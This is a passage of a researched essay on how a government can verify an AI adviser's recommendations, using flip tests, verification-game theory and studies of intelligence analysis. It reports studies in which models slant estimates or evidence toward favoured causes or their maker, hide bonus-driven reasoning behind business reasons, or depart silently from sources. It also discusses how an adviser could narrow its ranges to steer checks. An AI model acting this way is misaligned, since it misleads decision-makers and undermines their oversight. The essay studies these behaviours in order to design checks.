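A recommendation fails a tier if it reverses even once. One that fails tier 0 or tier 1 gets the label No Warrant, because the model doesn't reliably recommend that option even in the situation the user described. One that first fails at tier 2 gets Conditional Warrant, and one that fails only tier 3 gets Basic Warrant. A recommendation that passes every tier gets Strong Warrant. Vardi and Sedoc call the result a reliance certificate.

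They tested seven models on 100 questions from 22 everyday and professional topics:

| Model | Failed tier 0 or 1 | First failed tier 2 | Failed only tier 3 | Passed all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25 | 26 | 13 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 25 | 14 | 31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39 | 17 | 12 | 32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 20 | 11 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 47 | 17 | 9 | 27 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
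| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | 3 | 1 | 15 |

Altogether, 343 of the 700 recommendations (49%) reversed when the model was given the same decision again, in the same or different words. Within each family, more capable models did better, but even GPT-5.6-sol failed on a quarter of the questions.

The standard is strict, since a model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time has about a 40% chance of departing from it at least once in ten repeats. When two options are nearly equal, changing the answer between runs may also be reasonable. Vardi and Sedoc accept this and treat such variation as a sign that the model has no strong preference.

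Tier 2 is the most useful for choosing what to verify, because a reversal there points to a fact worth checking. If an adviser recommends the gas reserve in general, but not for a country whose supplier has threatened to retaliate, the government should find out how its own supplier would react.

Vardi and Sedoc also tested the labels on 40 questions with expected labels. Subject experts wrote and labelled half of the questions, and other experts reviewed the labels for the rest. For all six models tested, the average label never fell as the expected label rose, and the trend was statistically significant for five. The label matched the expected one exactly in 30% of cases for GPT-4.1-nano and 60% for GPT-5.6-sol. So the certificate puts recommendations in roughly the right order, but individual labels are often wrong.

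The labels also contain information that a model's stated confidence does not. One question was whether a music artist should prefer to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4-mini both reported 100% confidence but changed their answers when asked the identical question again. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 45% confidence in its choice of whether Spanish or Russian was more useful to learn, but that choice passed every test.

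Vardi and Sedoc caution that the certificate doesn't establish that a recommendation is correct. It covers only the variations someone thought to try, so a recommendation may get a Strong Warrant label only because nobody tried the variation that would have reversed it. A "stubborn" model that always gives the same answer would get Strong Warrant for everything. They add that the certificate doesn't by itself determine when to act, which also depends on what is at stake and whether the decision can be undone.

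### Advice that changes when it shouldn't

A 30% chance of a cut-off can also be described as a 70% chance that the gas keeps flowing. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of rewording changes AI advice. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, each with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of a good outcome. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to questions that gave either the chance of success or the matching chance of failure.

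The answer changed in 32.4% of cases. The rate ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini, and was 33% for GPT-5. Direct reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" when a model read the chance of success to "no" when it read the chance of failure. A leader who counted only reversals would miss most of these changes, even though "uncertain" and "no" can lead to different decisions.

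Zhang and colleagues also asked three of the models the same questions several times, and the answers disagreed much less than when the wording changed. When they restated the probabilities in a standard form, the share of answers that changed fell from 34% to 7%. It is therefore sensible to give an adviser both probabilities, "30% cut-off, 70% no cut-off", in every version of a flip test.

The order of the options can also affect an AI's recommendation. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, had twelve models choose among five invented hotels whose ratings, prices and other features varied at random. A top guest rating raised a hotel's chance of selection by 31.6 percentage points, and a high price lowered it by 30.0. On average, being listed first had the same effect as a price cut of about $12 a night, and for one model the effect was about ten times the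 average.

Varying all the features at random like this is an efficient way to run many flip tests, because each run provides information about every feature. An office that asks an AI system for many similar recommendations could vary its premises in the same way.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, added irrelevant praise to options that were slightly worse than the best one. For example, they might say that a paper's software had 12,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or that a chief executive highly recommended a job applicant. Models including Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 often chose the praised option, even though they could identify the better one. Tang and colleagues deliberately kept the differences in quality small, because strong models tend to disregard the praise when one option is clearly better. Careful controls are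 therefore most important when the options are close in quality.

### Advice that stays the same when it should change

Investment advice is supposed to reflect a client's whole situation. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) asked each of four OpenAI models to build portfolios for the same 1,000 invented clients. They then fitted a simple statistical model to predict the portfolios from the clients' details, and measured how much each detail contributed to the prediction.

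For most of the models, the client's stated tolerance for risk accounted for 57–88% of the predictive weight. The models recommended shares to clients who called themselves aggressive and bonds to cautious ones. Age and the number of years until the client needed the money mattered much less, and income hardly mattered. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four models, spread the weight more evenly. Letting the models search the web helped only in some cases.

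There is no agreed weight for risk tolerance, and a human adviser might also put it first. Ross and Lo argue only that a single detail should not be nearly enough to predict the advice. A flip test could show the problem concretely by changing when the client will need the money from thirty years to two. If the recommended portfolio stays the same, something is wrong with the advice.

AI advice on business strategy may have a similar problem. In a study led by Esade Business School and summarised by the researchers in *Harvard Business Review*, seven models chose between pairs of strategies, such as using technology to replace workers or to support them. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that across 15,000 simulations the models usually chose the same fashionable option, whatever the company's situation. Rewording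 the question or asking for pros and cons often made little difference.

These results are hard to interpret without knowing how often the details should have changed the answer. If supporting workers is the better strategy for most companies, a good adviser will usually recommend it. But these models come close to the stubborn adviser that Vardi and Sedoc describe. Their advice would do well on tests that repeat or reword the question, and a company could easily mistake that consistency for good judgment. A flip test should therefore include at least one change so large that any competent adviser would reverse its recommendation, such as adding that the gas reserve's cavern leaks.

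### Stated reasons

An AI adviser's explanation can mislead readers about what its recommendation depends on, although reading it is quicker than changing what the adviser is told. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested models by planting cues in their prompts, such as a suggested answer to an exam question. If removing a cue changes the model's answer, the cue affected that answer, whether or not the explanation mentioned it.

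A language model writes an explanation the way it writes any other text, by producing words that fit what came before. A plausible explanation for choosing a hotel mentions its rating and price, but not that it was first on the list, even if that decided the choice, because people rarely give such reasons.

In the hotel study, the models' stated reasons matched fairly well with the features that influenced them, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.85, but both kinds of error appeared. The models almost never mentioned list position or the number of reviews, which did influence them, and often cited the brand, which had very little effect.

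Stated reasons can also be less stable than the choices they explain. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), models chose between options and named the attribute that mattered most. When the researchers varied the prompts, pairs of answers agreed on the choice 73% of the time and on the key attribute 62% of the time. In one setting, about hospitals, making the options equal on an attribute shifted the stated reason more readily than the choice. The reasons weren't arbitrary, though, since attributes that had more influence on the choices also had more influence on the stated reasons.

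Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether deleting single steps from this reasoning changed the answers of 16 models. In general-purpose models, it rarely did. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained to reason, deleting a step changed the answer 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24% of the time on medical questions. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the deleted step, since another step may have supported the same conclusion.

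*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that models asked to represent a source document faithfully sometimes departed from it, which could directly affect flip tests. When the source opposed the model's leanings, Claude Sonnet argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation and then departed from it in 65% of cases. GPT-4o typically departed from the source without mentioning this in its reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful, with 81% of its reasoning free of such problems.

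If we change a premise and tell the adviser that the probability of a cut-off is 0.15, it might silently use a higher figure because of what it has read about the supplier. Its recommendation would then stay the same even if it depended heavily on the probability. We can ask the adviser to use the stated figures and show its calculation, but it might still use others without our noticing. An unchanged recommendation is therefore weaker evidence that the premise doesn't matter than a changed one is that it does.

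### Two kinds of dependence

A premise can be load-bearing for the argument without affecting the adviser's answer, and the reverse can happen too. Here are four claims from the gas memo, with invented results for the flip tests:

| Change to the memo | Does the formula's answer change? | Does the adviser's? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a cut-off is 0.15, not 0.30 | Yes | Yes |
| Loss avoided is 6 billion, not 10 billion | Yes | No |
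| The reserve creates 40 permanent jobs, not 4,000 | No | Yes |
| The last cut-off was a week earlier | No | No |

The first two claims are still the ones to check, but the flip test also shows a problem with how the adviser handles the loss avoided. If an investigation finds that the true figure is 6 billion, the adviser will still recommend the reserve after being told. The government should then rely on the formula, or on a person who understands it.

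The jobs claim needs a different response. The adviser may be counting jobs as a benefit that the formula leaves out, which would mean the flip test has uncovered an unstated premise. If the government cares about jobs, it can add them to the calculation and check the number. Or the claim may simply make the reserve sound attractive, as the irrelevant praise did for the job applicants. The government could test this by replacing the claim with something pleasant but useless, such as an architecture prize for the cavern's entrance. If support for buying returns to 18 of 20, the adviser was probably responding to the tone.

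When a memo has no formula and nobody can write one, flip tests may be the best available guide to which premises matter. They take very little effort compared with eight days of an analyst's work, so a government can run them on every premise in the memo. But they can miss a premise that the adviser wrongly ignores, so someone who knows the subject should also read the list and mark the premises that ought to have changed the answer.

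## What if the adviser can foresee or shape the checks?

So far, the government has taken its ranges from people who know each subject. A busier government might instead take them from the AI system that wrote the memo, which would let the system influence which of its own claims the government checks.

A perfect check on the cut-off was worth 0.55 billion when the probability was either 0.1 or 0.5. If the AI system instead reports a range of 0.25 to 0.35, no figure in that range reverses the decision, so the calculated value of the check falls to zero and the government uses its analyst-days for something else.

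An adviser that favoured the purchase could give a narrow range on purpose, but an honest, overconfident one would give the same range. The memo looks the same in both cases. (An adviser can also change the value of a check by leaving out an option.)

The check regains some value if the government distrusts the adviser's range a little. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that the range is right, a 10% chance that the true probability is 0.1, and a 10% chance that it is 0.5. Buying would be a 1.1 billion mistake if the probability were 0.1, so the check is worth 10% of that, or 0.11 billion.

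### How narrow are AI ranges?

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models for 95% ranges on 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. The ranges contained the true figure 9–44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), 99% ranges contained the true figure 65% of the time.

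Newer models have done much better on at least one kind of question. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economic studies and asked them to forecast the results. The models' 80% ranges contained the result about 80% of the time, and were wider for effects that were harder to predict. Overconfidence is therefore not inevitable, though forecasting one foreign government's behaviour is a different task from forecasting experimental results.

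Hobor and colleagues also show how to correct ranges that are too narrow. We compare a model's earlier ranges with the actual outcomes, work out how much wider they should have been, and widen new ones by the same factor. If the adviser's past ranges needed to be four times as wide, 0.25–0.35 becomes 0.10–0.50, which again includes the threshold of 0.22. This requires a record of similar forecasts with known outcomes, which a government making a single decision may not have.

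### One check and a biased speaker

Economists have studied what to do when an adviser has an interest in the decision and the listener can't check everything. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) models a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request, whether or not it is justified. Two facts determine whether the request is justified. The speaker knows both, but the listener can check only one. In one of the paper's examples, the speaker is a consultant who wants a project to go ahead whatever the facts are. The listener chooses a rule in advance for what to check after each possible claim and when to accept, aiming to make as few wrong decisions as possible.

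Suppose a project has two scores, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and is worthwhile if they add up to at least 1. A listener who always checks the same score, and accepts the project if that score is at least 1/2, is wrong a quarter of the time. If the listener instead lets a biased adviser choose which score to show, and accepts if it is at least 2/3, the listener is wrong only a sixth of the time. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better. So it can be sensible to let a biased adviser choose the check, as long as the listener sets the standard.

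In other cases the listener should choose at random which fact to check. Say there are three facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and the request is justified if at least two are true. The best rule without randomness is wrong a quarter of the time. If the speaker must instead name two true facts, and the listener tosses a coin to decide which to check, the error rate falls to 3/16. A speaker with only one true fact must also name a false one, which the listener will check half the time. If the speaker knew whether the listener would check the first or second fact named, the speaker could always put the true one in that position.

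For problems with two facts, Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the listener never needs more randomness than one toss of a fair coin, and often needs none. The gas reserve is a case where a coin would do harm. Buying is worthwhile only if the supplier is hostile and the reserve will be full. Imagine an adviser that knows both facts and always says that both are true. If the government can check only one, these are its chances of buying when it shouldn't:

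| Rule | Chance of a wrong purchase |
|---|---|
| Always check the supplier | 5% |
| Always check the filling | 45% |
| Toss a coin | 25% |

The government should always check the supplier, even though the adviser can foresee this and lie safely about the filling.

Random checks don't make the speaker honest in this model. A speaker with a bad case loses nothing by lying, because the listener would have refused an honest request anyway.

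### Checks in proportion to the claims

Honesty becomes possible when the adviser has something to lose. *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) models a sender who wants to make the best possible impression and a receiver who wants to learn all the qualities but can check only one.

Their main example is a job candidate who wants to appear to have the highest possible total of maths and coding skill. The firm has time for one test. It asks the candidate to choose the probability of getting the maths test, and assumes that the two probabilities are in proportion to the two skills. Suppose the candidate's true skills are 60 in maths and 20 in coding, so the honest choice is 75%:

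| Chosen probability of the maths test | Total the firm infers from the maths test | Total it infers from the coding test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60 + 20 = 80 | 20 + 60 = 80 | 80 |
| 50% | 60 + 60 = 120 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 80 |
| 90% | 60 + 6.7 = 66.7 | 20 + 180 = 200 | 80 |

The average is always 80, so the candidate gains nothing by lying, and one who dislikes risk would rather be honest. The firm learns how good the candidate is at both skills from one test.

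The same idea works for separate benefits of the gas reserve. The adviser claims an expected saving of 2.7 billion and rent from the neighbour of 2.2 billion, a total of 4.9 billion. Suppose it wants the reserve to look as valuable as possible. The government can check the rent with probability 2.2 ÷ 4.9, or 45%, and otherwise check the saving, treating the whole case as worthless if the check fails. An adviser that invents the rent gets credit for 4.9 billion 55% of the time and for nothing otherwise, which averages 2.7 billion, the same as it would get by telling the truth. The government would need to check a larger claimed rent with a higher probability, so its choice of check has to depend on what the adviser says.

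The scheme fails when benefits multiply. The saving of 2.7 billion is a product, and it is zero if the reserve can't be filled. An adviser that admits this would get no credit, so it gains by lying if there is any chance that the government will check the cut-off instead. The same is true of a lie about the cut-off. To deter both lies, the government would always have to check both premises. Carroll and Egorov prove that nobody can learn everything from a single check in such cases. Random checking is therefore a poor substitute for a larger verification budget when a recommendation needs several premises to be true together.

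### What the models assume

Carroll and Egorov's scheme requires the receiver to know what the sender wants, which is harder when the sender is an AI. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) points out that a politician can judge a human adviser by their track record, affiliations and commitments, but can't inspect a language model's training data or the procedures that shaped its answers. The model's biases may also change from one version to the next.

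Even a small difference in aims can distort advice. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik analyse an adviser who recommends one of several projects and agrees with the decision-maker about everything except the value of choosing none. To keep the decision-maker from rejecting them all, the adviser sometimes recommends a project the decision-maker is more likely to accept, even though both would be better off with another.

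The models also assume that the adviser knows the truth and that a check reveals it exactly. An AI system may be mistaken, and rejecting its whole memo after one failed check could then discard good advice. Carroll and Egorov acknowledge that this works badly when senders are slightly wrong about themselves. The version in which the sender chooses the probabilities is more robust, and in one example they constructed, it still reveals almost everything when the check is slightly inaccurate.

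Finally, both models start with a fixed list of facts, whereas an AI adviser writes its own list. It can leave out the supplier's reaction, or call the risk of a cut-off "substantial" without giving a number. Making checks easier may even encourage vagueness, as it does in the theoretical model of *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025). One remedy is to penalize vagueness. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) models AI agents that check one another's proposals on a limited budget, and in its model a proposal without checkable claims is at a disadvantage. A government could similarly refuse to consider a memo that gives no probability for the cut-off.

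### Evidence of slanted advice

AI models sometimes slant what they present without being asked to. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. A model that ignored the bet would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed there about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did 58% of the time. Claude models often kept revising an estimate until it crossed the threshold, while stating in their reasoning that they were being accurate. Gemini's reasoning more often acknowledged the bet's influence.

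This is a good reason not to tell an AI adviser that the recommendation changes at 0.22 before it has estimated the probability of a cut-off.

Models can also slant their choice of evidence. In another of Betley and colleagues' tests, a user was deciding whether to leave an interesting job and asked for relevant research. One well-known paper suggests that people can make a dull job more interesting. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the new job was at Anthropic, which made the model, and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Every citation could pass a check even though the selection was biased. Fable mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about half its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but most of the other models almost never did. OpenAI's models showed no bias towards their own company on this test.

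An adviser's recommendations can also depend on whom it reports to. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) told eight models about a fictional company whose chief executive would get a bonus if profits reached a target. Cutting research or marketing would raise current profits at the expense of later ones. The models recommended larger cuts when the company was about to miss the target than when it was about to reach it. The difference was 8.1% of the budget when the model reported to the chief executive and 4.3% when it reported to an outside auditor. The gap between these two figures is modest and statistically uncertain (p = 0.065), though it is clearer when the results for the auditor and the board are combined (p = 0.027). The models were mostly small or old, and three of the eight showed no significant effect of the bonus when they reported to the chief executive.

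So and Imas print one case in which the model concluded in its reasoning that the cut would secure the bonus, but its advice gave only business reasons. Reading the advice would not have revealed this. A flip test might reveal such reasoning if the government asks the same question once on behalf of the minister who wants the reserve and once on behalf of the auditor.

Some slants are easy to remove. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) studied models that recommended sponsored products and found that a user request of about thirty tokens eliminated the effect in every model tested, except for harmful products.

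Researchers have shown all this only in constructed settings. Betley and colleagues created their tasks for the study, developed most of them on Claude models, and describe many of the biases as small. None of these experiments tested whether a model would narrow a range to discourage a check. But they show that an adviser can favour one answer without disclosing it, which is enough to justify some precautions that take little effort.

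### Outside ranges and rival advisers

The most direct precaution is to get the ranges from experts who haven't seen the adviser's figures. For the cut-off, they only need to say whether the probability could plausibly be below 0.22, not give a full range. This takes far less time than an eight-day check.

Its weakness is that people also give ranges that are too narrow. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models, like people, are overconfident, especially on hard tasks. Asking several experts and using their lowest and highest answers as the range helps, but if the government asks enough people, almost every premise will seem worth checking. A second AI system is cheaper but may share the first one's errors.

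The government could also ask another adviser for the strongest premise against the recommendation. With an AI system this costs almost nothing, although someone has to assess the answer. That adviser will produce an objection whether or not a good one exists, so it makes sense to ask for one premise and the evidence that would settle whether it is true, rather than a long list.

A second adviser offers less protection if the first can predict its answers. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser that anticipates what a widely available AI assistant will say and adjusts its own recommendation to compensate. Suppose the adviser wants the government to use a cut-off probability of 0.30 and knows that the assistant will say 0.20. If the government averages the two, the adviser can say 0.40. In the model, the adviser gets exactly the result it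 wants if the government always consults the assistant or never does, and falls short only when it can't be sure whether the government will. The government should therefore avoid announcing which second adviser it will use, and compare the two advisers' reasons instead of averaging their numbers.

### Checking some premises at random

If an adviser has made a premise look unimportant, a ranking based on the adviser's figures will never lead anyone to check it. The government can guard against this by keeping part of its checking budget for premises chosen at random from the bottom of the list.

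With ten analyst-days, the government can check both the cut-off and the filling, which is worth 0.65 billion. If it keeps two of those days for random checks, it can't check the filling, and the value of the planned checks falls to 0.55 billion. Losing 0.10 billion is a lot for two random checks, so here it would be better to find extra days for them.

Random checks are also unlikely to find a particular error. Suppose the memo has 30 low-ranked premises and five are seriously wrong. Two random checks have a 31% chance of finding at least one of them. Random checks are more useful to an office that relies on the same adviser repeatedly. If the office makes two checks on each of ten such memos, its chance of finding at least one error rises to about 98%, and it can then look harder at everything else the adviser has told it.

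The government should not ask an AI system to make the random choice. When Betley and colleagues asked models to pick one of two leisure activities at random, most tended to pick the one they had rated higher. Giving them a clock as a source of random numbers didn't solve this, because a model could read the time before deciding which activity that time stood for. Someone in the office should number the premises before rolling the dice.

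## Do these methods improve decisions in practice?

Rolling dice takes a minute, but most of the other methods take hours or days, so it matters whether people who use them make better decisions. The calculations don't show this, because they assume that people choose the right checks, carry them out properly and act on the results. Intelligence agencies have long used similar methods, and researchers have recently run several experiments on people who check AI advice.

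### Assumption checks in intelligence reports

US intelligence agencies train analysts in structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods such as the key assumptions check. RAND researchers Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) report in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that the agencies had made little effort to find out whether these techniques improve analysis. The researchers found little or no evidence that any particular technique corrects the thinking errors it is meant to correct.

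They then reviewed 63 intelligence products themselves:

| Sample | Products | Used a structured technique | Built around a key assumptions check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long CIA assessments, two weeks of July 2014 | 29 | 6 | 1 |
| National Intelligence Council, July 2014 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency, 2013 | 20 | 8 | 0 |

Some analysts may have checked their assumptions without saying so. Artner and colleagues think this unlikely for most of the CIA assessments, because nearly all of them included a note on how the analysts did the research.

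The one paper built around a key assumptions check identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. For each one, it gave the evidence for and against, the analysts' confidence, any dissent, and how much the conclusion depended on it. The reviewers thought it was good analysis for specialists but unsuitable for a senior reader who wanted a single forecast. A minister may well want the same, so staff would have to reduce such a paper to the one or two assumptions that could change the decision.

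Listing assumptions was more common than questioning them. Many of the National Intelligence Council's papers opened with a list of key assumptions but offered no alternative to the main judgment. One of its memos relied on a crucial assumption that the reviewers thought open to challenge, and they suggested an explicit check would have helped.

Papers that used a structured technique considered a wider range of outcomes, and they tended to distinguish more clearly between assumptions and judgments and to make their reasoning easier to follow. But nobody assigned the techniques at random, so better analysts or more suitable subjects could explain the difference. The reviewers could also see which papers used a technique when they judged quality, and they didn't assess whether any paper's conclusions were accurate. Part of the result is almost true by definition, because ten of the 18 papers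 that used a technique used alternative scenarios, which necessarily involve considering several outcomes. Artner and colleagues present the review only as a pilot for a larger study.

Analysts may skip the techniques because they don't consider them valuable. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation, reports a survey of 80 analysts at one US agency in which one in three said they never used the techniques. Analysts who had more training in them, or who valued them more, were more likely to use them. Time pressure made no significant difference, although nearly everyone the RAND researchers interviewed said many analysts find the techniques too slow.

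### Experiments on competing hypotheses

Researchers have run more controlled experiments on a related technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how well each piece fits each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it counts as the most likely.

The technique ignores evidence in favour of a hypothesis, which can produce odd results. Suppose there are five reports about the gas supplier's plans. Four fit a cut-off very well and one strongly conflicts with it, so the cut-off scores −2. The same reports contain almost nothing about a rival hypothesis, that the supplier only wants a higher price, but one slightly conflicts with it, so it scores −1. The technique then ranks the price rise as more likely, although no report supports it.

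Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half, chosen at random, used the technique after a half-day of training, while the others worked however they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. The right answer was the tribe with the highest probability, 46%.

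| What the analysts did | Trained group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 characteristics as relevant | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well the evidence distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Tested the conclusion against changed assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

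The trained analysts did several sensible things more often, but they chose the right tribe about as often as the others. One reason may be that the technique has no step for considering how common each tribe is. An official would make the same mistake by studying the gas supplier's latest speeches and ignoring how often it has cut anyone off.

The groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The difference in accuracy was 3 percentage points (95% interval about −24 to 29), so the technique could be quite helpful or quite harmful.

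The fourth row is the most relevant to choosing premises. Only one of the 25 untrained analysts tested their conclusion against changed assumptions, whereas most of the analysts whose instructions included this step did so. People apparently don't do sensitivity analysis unless someone asks them to. The analysis had little chance of improving their answers, though, because finding the assumption that matters most is mainly useful to someone who can then check it, and these analysts already had all the evidence and knew it was accurate.

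*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) summarises another analysis of the same experiment, which found the trained analysts' probabilities less coherent and marginally less accurate. Coherent probabilities follow basic rules. For example, the man belonged to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. The totals averaged 177% in the trained group and 154% in the untrained group. The differences in these totals and in accuracy could both be due to chance.

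Karvetski and Mandel ran a more realistic test with 227 Canadian graduates who were recruited online and were not intelligence analysts. Participants judged whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The evidence used words such as "likely" and came from informants of varying reliability. Using the technique did not make people's probabilities more coherent on any of several measures. The experiment couldn't measure accuracy because the cases had no known right answers.

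In an earlier experiment they describe, people using the technique treated two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. An official checking AI advice could make the same mistake with two AI systems' opinions listed in separate rows of a table.

However, the dissertation also reviewed a sample of studies and found moderate to strong evidence for the techniques of competing hypotheses, brainstorming and devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the prevailing view. But its review also suggested that weighing evidence matters more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which is a problem for competing hypotheses because that technique counts only contrary evidence. Artner and colleagues are less positive about devil's advocacy and cite studies in which it sometimes made people more confident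 in the view they already held.

### Accuracy or transparency?

Defenders of structured techniques can reply that the techniques have aims besides accuracy. Artner and colleagues report the argument that a visible chain of reasoning lets readers substitute their own assumptions and challenge the conclusion. This would help a government even if the techniques didn't make analysts right more often. For example, a minister who knows that the case for the gas reserve depends on the supplier being hostile can ask a diplomat about the supplier.

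However, these methods help only if the written reasoning is the reasoning that produced the conclusion. In the tribe experiment, nine of the 25 trained analysts reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table, while all 16 untrained analysts whose work allowed the comparison reached one that matched. Dhami and colleagues say this supports warnings from critics, including Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock in 2018, that structured techniques can make judgments less consistent. A reader who checked the rows of those nine tables would have been verifying premises that the conclusion didn't follow from. The same could happen with an AI adviser's stated reasons.

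Another defence is that these experiments mostly test people working alone, whereas agencies intend the techniques for groups. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) describes a study in which groups of professional analysts reasoned and drafted reports together on an online platform, using a new technique called "Contending Analyses". Their reports were better reasoned than those that analysts wrote with their usual methods, by 1.37 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average report from the platform was better than about 91% of the others.

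That is a large effect, but the study changed several things at once, so the platform, the group work or the technique could have produced it. The study also scored reports on their reasoning, and a well-reasoned report can still reach a wrong conclusion.

### Thresholds and the value of information

For the more mathematical methods, the medical threshold studies showed how a guideline panel could save work, but they did not test whether patients did better as a result. *Best-of-Evidence* measured results and found small gains, but in AI answers rather than human decisions.

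We need evidence on whether people put reasonable probabilities into value-of-information calculations and act on the results, although the mathematics itself doesn't need experimental testing.

Requiring the calculation, as the Netherlands does, doesn't guarantee that it influences decisions, because a committee can read the figures and still fund the study it already preferred.

A research funder could measure that influence fairly easily by having its committee rank the proposals before and after seeing the calculated values, then counting how many moved into or out of the group the funder can afford. This would show whether the calculation changed choices, but not whether it improved them. To test for improvement, the funder could select some studies by each ranking and later compare how often the results changed a treatment decision and how much patients gained.

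### Do people look at the evidence?

A leader who receives an AI recommendation may have no training in these methods. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to read two evidence documents and had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

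Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, people clicked 10–28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that the difference is partly because their evidence was on the same screen as the verdict. If so, anyone preparing an AI memo for a minister should put the seller's offer next to the price and the engineer's report next to the filling date, rather than in an appendix.

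Reading the evidence did not always stop people from accepting a wrong verdict:

| What the AI system explained | Opened all the evidence | Used a correct verdict | Used a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for its verdict | 57% | 76% | 39% |
| Reasons for its uncertainty | 55% | 71% | 32% |
| Nothing | 83% | 73% | 36% |

People who got no explanation opened much more of the evidence, but they accepted wrong verdicts about as often as the groups that got one. The explanations may have included enough of the evidence to make up for those groups reading less of it.

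Across all groups, people used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, so their checking helped. If an AI system were wrong about 10% of its claims and people behaved the same way, about 5% of the claims they accepted would be wrong. They would also send 27% of the correct claims for more research, which would use up part of the verification budget.

The experiment's design probably affected these figures. In an early version, the researchers set no time limit and asked three people only whether each claim was true. These people often concentrated on the evidence and paid little attention to the AI system, so the researchers changed the question and added a time limit. This is weak evidence for asking staff "Is this premise true?" instead of "Do you accept the AI's view of it?"

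### Following wrong advice

People accept AI answers even when they have time to think for themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used reasoning questions adapted from a test known for its tempting wrong answers. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and hidden instructions made it answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

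Participants chose to consult the AI assistant on more than half the questions. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without an assistant when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. In the later experiments, time pressure and the combination of feedback with payment for correct answers each changed overall performance, but faulty advice still lowered accuracy. People who trusted AI more tended to defer to it more.

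"Surrender" may be too harsh a word for this. On these figures, access to the assistant improves average accuracy if the assistant is right more than 37.5% of the time (15 ÷ 40), and current models answer most short reasoning questions correctly. Following such an assistant without much thought can be a sensible way to save effort on a quiz. Doing the same with a memo about a 2 billion purchase is more dangerous, because a single wrong premise can waste the money and nobody knows in advance which premise it is.

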